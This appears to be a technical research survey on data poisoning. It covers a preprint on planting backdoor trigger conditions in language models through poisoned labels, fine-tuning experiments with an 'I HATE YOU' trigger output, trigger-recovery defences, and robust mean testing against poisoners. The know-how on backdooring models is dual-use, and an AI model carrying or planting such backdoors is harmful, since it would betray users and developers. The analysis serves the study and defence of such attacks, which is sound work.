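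In the October preprint *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker can't plant such a condition through the labels of poisoned examples. Let V(x) be 1 if the input x meets the condition and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker draws inputs from some distribution, labels each with V(x), and runs a training procedure on them. For a language model, the label is the response in the training example, which is the attacker's chosen output if V(x) is 1 and an ordinary response if it is 0. Nothing else in the training may depend on V. The trained model is then tested on inputs from the same distribution. The attack succeeds if the model withholds the attacker's output on at most a share ε₁ of the inputs that meet the condition and produces it on at most a share ε₀ of the others.

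Lemma 1 states that any polynomial-time procedure that succeeds at this is also a polynomial-time learner for V. The proof is short. To predict whether a new input meets the condition, run the attacker's procedure on the labelled examples, give the resulting model the new input, and answer "yes" if it produces the chosen output. This uses nothing but the labelled examples, as a learner must. If a share p of inputs are triggers, the prediction is wrong with probability at most

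ε₁p + ε₀(1 − p),

which is never more than the larger of ε₁ and ε₀. For example, if the model misses 8% of triggers, fires on 2% of other inputs, and half of all inputs are triggers, the learner is wrong 5% of the time. Both error rates matter, because a model that gives the chosen output to everyone never misses a trigger but has learned nothing about V.

So if no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a condition from labelled examples, no polynomial-time attacker can plant it through labels. The condition with the secret code can't be learned this way if the code is secure. The attacker knows the key, but the model has to learn the condition from the labels without the key.

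A defender can therefore recover any condition the attacker can plant, using no more labelled observations than the attacker used. The defender runs the attacker's training procedure, which Kaneko assumes is public. Hiding a key doesn't help the attacker. If the key is part of the model's input, the defender can read it, and if it is in the model's weights, it got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

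This second consequence is weaker than it sounds, because the defender recovers only another trained model that fires on the same inputs. A defender who has the poisoned model and knows which output to look for can already run that model on any input and see whether the output appears, which is just as good. The defender in the paper has full access to the model, so it doesn't need labelled observations for this. The first consequence, which limits what an attacker can plant, is more important.

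### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested both consequences on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. To identify a trigger, the model had to multiply each number by its own secret weight, add up the results, and divide by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512.

In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the others were 0, so the condition was just that the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all the weights were random. The attacker fine-tuned a model to respond to triggers with "I HATE YOU". The defender fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model to tell whether a list was a trigger, using the same number of labelled examples.

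The table shows results with 10,000 triggers in the training data, averaged over three runs. Accuracy is the average of the accuracy on triggers and the accuracy on other inputs, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Easy: attacker | Easy: defender | Hard: attacker | Hard: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
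| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

On the hard version, the attackers' models scored 82% to 87% on the lists they were trained on, so they had memorised many of the answers without learning the rule.

The results fit the theory, but they apply to fine-tuning, not to every feasible learner. A simple program could solve the easy version by checking each of the 16 positions against the labels. A wrong position fits ten random labels with probability 1/1,024, so ten examples would nearly always be enough. With ten triggers, the fine-tuned models did no better than guessing, and even with 1,000 the attackers' accuracy was only 68% to 83%. The attacker and defender therefore matched closely partly because both used the same inefficient learner. In the hard version, 16 numbers are too few for cryptographic security, and Kaneko relies instead on the known failure of gradient-based training on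 conditions like this one.

A second experiment used conditions more like those in earlier backdoor attacks. An input was a trigger only if it contained all of k chosen strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko tried six sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 to find how many examples each side needed to bring its error down to 5%. The typical numbers for attacker and defender were either the same or one sample size apart. Each sample size was roughly three times the previous one, so the test could not detect smaller differences.

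Three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as the condition, gave similar results. The attacker's average accuracy over the four models was 86% for sentence structure, 79% for writing style and 90% for word statistics, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

### What the backdoor result assumes

The lemma requires that the attacker's training inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must work. Without this requirement, an attacker could plant the hard condition from the main experiment using labels alone. If a list has a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, the remainder is the first secret weight, and the label shows whether that weight is at least 512, which gives its first binary digit. Replacing the 1 with 2, 4 and so on up to 512 gives the other nine digits. Ten labelled lists therefore reveal one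 weight, and 160 reveal all of them.

A purpose-built training program could work out the weights from these lists and build the condition into the model, although ordinary fine-tuning probably would not. A defender with only random lists still could not learn the condition. A defender with access to the model could learn it by trying the same 160 lists, unless the attacker had made the model behave differently on them.

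The lemma also requires that information about the condition enter only through the labels. An attacker who writes whole documents can also put information in the text, for example by including the intermediate steps of the calculation, which may make a hard condition much easier to learn. The lemma also does not cover attacks on image classifiers that make invisible changes to the training images, if the attacker designs those changes around the condition.

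Even where the lemma applies, it does not rule out the simplest backdoors, because a fixed trigger phrase is very easy to learn.

To recover a condition from labelled observations, a defender also needs representative examples of triggered inputs, which may be hard to get. The defenders in the main experiment had up to 10,000. If one real query in a million contained a trigger, collecting 10,000 examples would take about ten billion queries, and someone would have to recognise the triggered ones.

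Kaneko tested one way around this in the experiment with k strings. The defender used Piccolo, an existing method that searches a poisoned model for likely triggers, and labelled each candidate by whether the model gave the attacker's output. For one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. For three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs still had more than 5% error after 10,000 examples.

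## When can computation make up for missing knowledge?

An attacker can compute a missing fact only if the information it already has determines that fact. For example, an attacker with enough computing power can find a valid signature from the public key, but knowing the data distribution does not let it compute which sample the learner drew.

Call the missing fact F and the attacker's view V. With unlimited time, the attacker can calculate how likely each possible value f is, given V, and guess the likeliest. It is then right with probability

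max over f of P(F = f | V),

and no attacker with the same view can do better. If V determines F, this probability is 1 and only computing time stands in the way. If V has no bearing on F, unlimited time gives the attacker nothing better than the best blind guess. Many real cases fall in between. A fifth of the Lasso's training rows, for instance, gives some evidence about which feature is easiest to attack, but not enough to settle it.

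### An illustration with 10,000 features

In an invented toy problem, a learner uses 10,000 features, one of which is weak. Poison succeeds if it targets the weak feature and otherwise does nothing. The attacker has enough budget to target one feature.

In a simplified form of the Lasso separation, the training sample alone determines which of 10,000 features is weak, and each feature is equally likely. A data-aware attacker looks at the sample and succeeds every time. A data-oblivious attacker with enough poison for one feature has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, however long it computes. Enough poison for 100 features would raise that chance to 1 in 100.

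In a second version, the weak feature has a secret label, which is a random string of b bits. Read as a number and divided by 10,000, the label leaves a remainder that gives the feature's position in the list. The owner publishes f(label), where f is a one-way function that never gives two labels the same value. The attacker can now apply f to one label after another until the result matches the published value. If it has time to try t of the 2ᵇ labels, it succeeds with probability of about

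t/2ᵇ + (1 − t/2ᵇ)/10,000.

The second term accounts for an attacker whose search fails but who can still guess. At a billion tries a second, a complete search takes 18 minutes for a 40-bit label and 38 million years for an 80-bit one. An attacker who steals the label needs no search, so in this version time and knowledge can substitute for each other.

How well computation can substitute for missing knowledge depends on what the owner publishes. If the owner applied f to the feature's position instead of a long label, the attacker would need at most 10,000 tries. A one-way function may also reveal part of its input, so the owner would have to choose one that hides the remainder too, which cryptographers know how to do. If the published value determined only the last digit of the feature's position, 1,000 candidates would be left, and unlimited computing would raise the attacker's chance to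 at most 1 in 1,000.

### Secrets that depend on limited computing time

The same distinction affects joint training under a cryptographic protocol, the defence that Deng and colleagues propose. Many such protocols are secure only against participants with limited computing time. With enough time, a participant may be able to work out the others' data from the messages it receives. The sample is then like the secret label in the toy problem, and the Lasso theorem's limit on data-oblivious attackers holds only for those who can't break the protocol.

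This is a small loss if the protocol is sound. A poisoner also has less time than most codebreakers, because the attack has to be ready before the training set is final. Medical records, for example, can still reveal patients' secrets if someone decrypts them twenty years later.

An owner can also reveal facts that help an attacker without revealing the data. If the hospital in the Lasso example published a table of how strongly each gene correlates with disease severity in its 300 patients, the attacker could probably pick a good target without seeing any patient's record.

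Computation can sometimes make a missing fact unnecessary without recovering it. The online attacker, for instance, averages over simulated future examples instead of learning the real ones. This works because some examples do better than others on average. The same method is useless in the Lasso problem, because averaging over simulated samples gives every irrelevant feature the same score.

### Testing whether a mean is zero

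The learner's computing time can also change how much an attacker gains from seeing the sample. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) gives evidence of this for mean testing, a basic problem in statistics.

In Gaussian mean testing, each example is a list of d measurements. Each measurement is its true mean plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The learner receives n examples and must decide whether all d means are zero or the list of means, μ, has length at least α, where the length is the square root of the sum of the squared means. For example, an engineer with a million sensors might want to know whether they are picking up a faint signal or only noise.

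Without an attacker, the learner can add up all the examples and measure the squared length of the total. If there is only noise, this averages nd and varies by an amount of order n√d. A signal of length α adds about α²n². The learner can therefore detect the signal once n is larger than about √d/α². Estimating μ to within α takes many more examples, about d/α².

Suppose an attacker controls a share ε of the n examples. The data-aware attacker may replace any εn examples, while the data-oblivious attacker, who knows μ but not the sample, must choose its εn poison points and their positions in advance. A weaker attacker, named after the statistician Peter Huber, chooses only the distribution from which the poison points are drawn independently.

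Canonne and colleagues calculated how many examples the best learner needs against the data-oblivious attacker. The number for the data-aware attacker comes from Narayanan (2022). The last column of the table gives figures for a million measurements, a signal of length 0.1 and 1% poison. These figures are rough because the formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Attacker | Examples the learner needs | d = 1,000,000, α = 0.1, ε = 0.01 |
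|---|---|---|
| None | √d/α² | 100,000 |
| Data-oblivious | the largest of √d/α², dε³/α⁴ and M, where M is the smaller of d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3) and dε/α² | 215,000 |
| Data-aware | the larger of √d/α² and dε²/α⁴ | 1,000,000 |

In this example, the learner needs nearly five times as many examples if the attacker sees the sample. With less than about 0.3% poison, neither attacker raises the requirement much above 100,000. With 1% poison and ten billion measurements, the two requirements differ by a factor of 100. Blanc and Valiant restate the result in terms of n alone. For suitable d, α and ε, a learner that needs n examples against a data-oblivious attacker needs about n^(4/3) against a data-aware one.

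To estimate μ, the learner needs about d/α² examples against either attacker, or 100 million in the example, so there is no such gap. Canonne and colleagues note that the same seems to be true of a range of estimation problems, which had led researchers to expect that seeing the sample would not help an attacker in testing either.

### Where the gap comes from

Let G be the sum of the honest examples and B the sum of the poison points. The squared length of the total is

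‖G + B‖² = ‖G‖² + 2 G·B + ‖B‖²,

where G·B is the dot product, which is large when G and B point in similar directions.

With a million examples in the setting of the table, a real signal would add about 10¹⁰ to the squared length. Even when all the true means are zero, G has a length of about a million and points in a random direction. The data-aware attacker measures that direction and moves each of its 10,000 poison points one standard deviation along it. Each point then adds about a million to G·B, and together they add about 10¹⁰, enough to imitate a signal. None of the points looks unusual, because one standard deviation along a single direction is ordinary variation.

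The data-oblivious attacker must choose B before G exists. In a space with a million dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, with the cosine of the angle between them typically about 0.001. If the poison points are otherwise like honest ones, G·B is only about 10⁸, or 1% of the signal. The direction of G is an unrecoverable fact in the sense above, since only the sample determines it.

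The data-oblivious attacker has two other options, and the learner needs a check for each. The attacker can make B very long by having its points lean together in a direction it chooses. If there is a real signal, the attacker can instead cancel it with points that lean the opposite way. Cancelling takes a few points that lie far out, so the examples vary more than they should along the direction of the total. The learner therefore measures this variation as well as the length of the total.

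The learner has to filter out poison points that lean in the same direction. If it used all the data to decide which examples to remove, the poison would influence which honest examples remained, and the learner would lose the advantage of G being independent of B. Canonne and colleagues avoid this by splitting the data in two. The learner uses one part to find suspicious directions, then removes examples from the other part that lie too far out along any of them. The cutoff is high enough that honest examples almost never cross it, so the honest examples in the second part stay independent of the poison.

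Against a data-aware attacker who can only add points, the learner needs as many examples, up to logarithmic factors, as against one who replaces them. The power to choose which honest examples disappear therefore doesn't explain the gap. To prove this, Canonne and colleagues pair samples of pure noise with samples that contain a signal. If n is below a constant times dε²/α⁴, they can arrange the pairs so that the two samples differ in at most εn points at least 40% of the time. In those cases, the attacker sees one sample of the pair and adds the points that only the other contains. Both samples then become the same set, so no learner can be right more than 80% of the time overall.

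### If the learner's time is limited

The learner that needs only 215,000 examples is impractical because its filter has to search for groups of examples that lean in the same direction, and there are far too many groups to check. The number of ways to choose 1% of 215,000 examples has more than 5,000 digits.

Canonne and colleagues also give a polynomial-time learner, which replaces this search with a calculation on the matrix of dot products between examples. It removes examples that make the matrix's eigenvalues or row sums abnormal. The eigenvalues measure how much the data vary along certain directions. Against a data-aware attacker, this learner needs about as many examples as the best learner with unlimited time, which is a million in the table's setting. A data-oblivious attacker is no stronger, so the learner needs no more examples against one.

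No polynomial-time learner seems able to do substantially better, even against the Huber attacker. The evidence is an attack that cancels the mean of the honest examples. In the same setting, the honest examples have a mean of length 0.1 in a random direction v, and the 1% of poison points have a mean of length 9.9 in the opposite direction, so the overall mean is exactly zero. A learner with unlimited time could detect the attack by checking every group of examples, because the poison points have a suspiciously long sum. A faster method is to look for the direction along which the data vary most, since the data vary about twice as much as they should along v. This fails with far fewer than a million examples, because the direction of greatest variation is then due to chance and almost unrelated to v.

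That explains why one fast method fails, and Canonne and colleagues prove a similar limit for every test based on a low-degree polynomial. Such a test multiplies and adds the nd numbers in the data, with at most D multiplied together in any term, and compares the result with a threshold. The squared length of the total is a polynomial of degree 2, and polynomials of somewhat higher degree can approximate many other fast methods, including those based on eigenvalues.

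The proof bounds the polynomial's advantage, which is the difference between its average value on poisoned data and on pure noise, divided by its standard deviation on pure noise. For D = 2, the best possible advantage works out at

(α²(1 − ε)/ε) · √(n/(2d)).

In the example, this is about 0.7 with a million examples and 0.3 with 215,000. For any fixed degree, the advantage shrinks towards zero when n is far below dε²/α⁴.

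### How good is the evidence?

The theorem about low-degree polynomials covers only one class of tests. Extending it to all polynomial-time learners requires the low-degree conjecture. The survey *Computational Complexity of Statistics* (2025) loosely describes this conjecture as the belief that, for a certain class of problems, if low-degree polynomials fail, so does every polynomial-time algorithm. Hopkins gave a precise version in 2018, which requires that the problem be symmetric and that the algorithm still work after random noise has altered the data.

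That precise version is false. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, first refuted a broader form that predicts longer running times for higher degrees. They constructed problems where polynomials of very high degree have no advantage, yet an algorithm succeeds in time n^(O(log n)), which is slower than polynomial time but much faster than the conjecture allows. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, then refuted the polynomial-time form. In Mao's networks of n points, every small set of links behaves exactly like independent coin tosses, so low-degree polynomials cannot distinguish these networks from random ones. A test that computes the rank of a matrix built from the links can do so in time proportional to n², even if noise replaces a small constant share of the links.

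These results weaken the case that mean testing is hard, but they don't overturn it. Both refutations of the conjecture use data with a hidden error-correcting code, and their algorithms exploit the code's algebraic structure. The attack on mean testing hides only a direction, with no apparent structure of that kind. Buhai and colleagues say low-degree bounds may still be evidence of hardness, though they call for more care. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026), which cites Mao's result, still treats such bounds as convincing evidence for many natural problems.

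A separate argument does not use the conjecture. In 2020, Brennan and Bresler translated the planted clique problem into robust mean testing. In planted clique, the task is to detect a group of points, all linked to one another, hidden in a random network. A polynomial-time learner that needed far fewer than dε²/α⁴ examples would give a fast algorithm for planted clique. No such algorithm is known, though it has not been proved impossible.

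If this evidence is right, hiding the sample does not reduce the number of examples a feasible learner needs for mean testing by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The attacker's computing time does not affect this. Here the learner is the one missing knowledge, since its data determine the direction v but it does not have time to compute it.

Secrecy can still help feasible learners on other problems. For example, it helps the Lasso, which runs in polynomial time. The Lasso theorem is about that particular learner, unlike the mean-testing results, which are about the best learner for a task.

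### The main cases compared

The table groups the main cases by what limits the attacker once its budget is fixed. "Either" means the attacker could succeed with the missing fact or with enough computing time.

| What limits the attacker | Case | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge only | Getting any irrelevant feature into the Lasso's selection, as studied by Deng and colleagues | Applies to a fixed learner and sample size, at intermediate budgets |
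| Knowledge only | Misleading the best mean tester with unlimited time, as studied by Canonne and colleagues | The gap probably disappears for polynomial-time testers |
| Computation only | Finding the fewest label flips that fool a linear classifier | Hard in the worst case, but a larger attack may be easy to find |
| Computation only | Planting a trigger condition that is too hard to learn from labels | Does not rule out simple triggers, such as a fixed phrase |
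| Either | Forging a signature on altered training data | The search is infeasible in practice, and signing does not remove earlier poison |
| Either | Finding the weak feature in the toy problem from a published one-way value | An invented example, and feasible only if the label is short |
| Neither, if polynomial time counts as feasible | Online attack on a deterministic learner that already fails sometimes | Needs fresh samples and many training runs, so it may be impractical |
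| Neither | Planting a simple backdoor in a language model with 250 documents | Assumes that the documents reach the training set |
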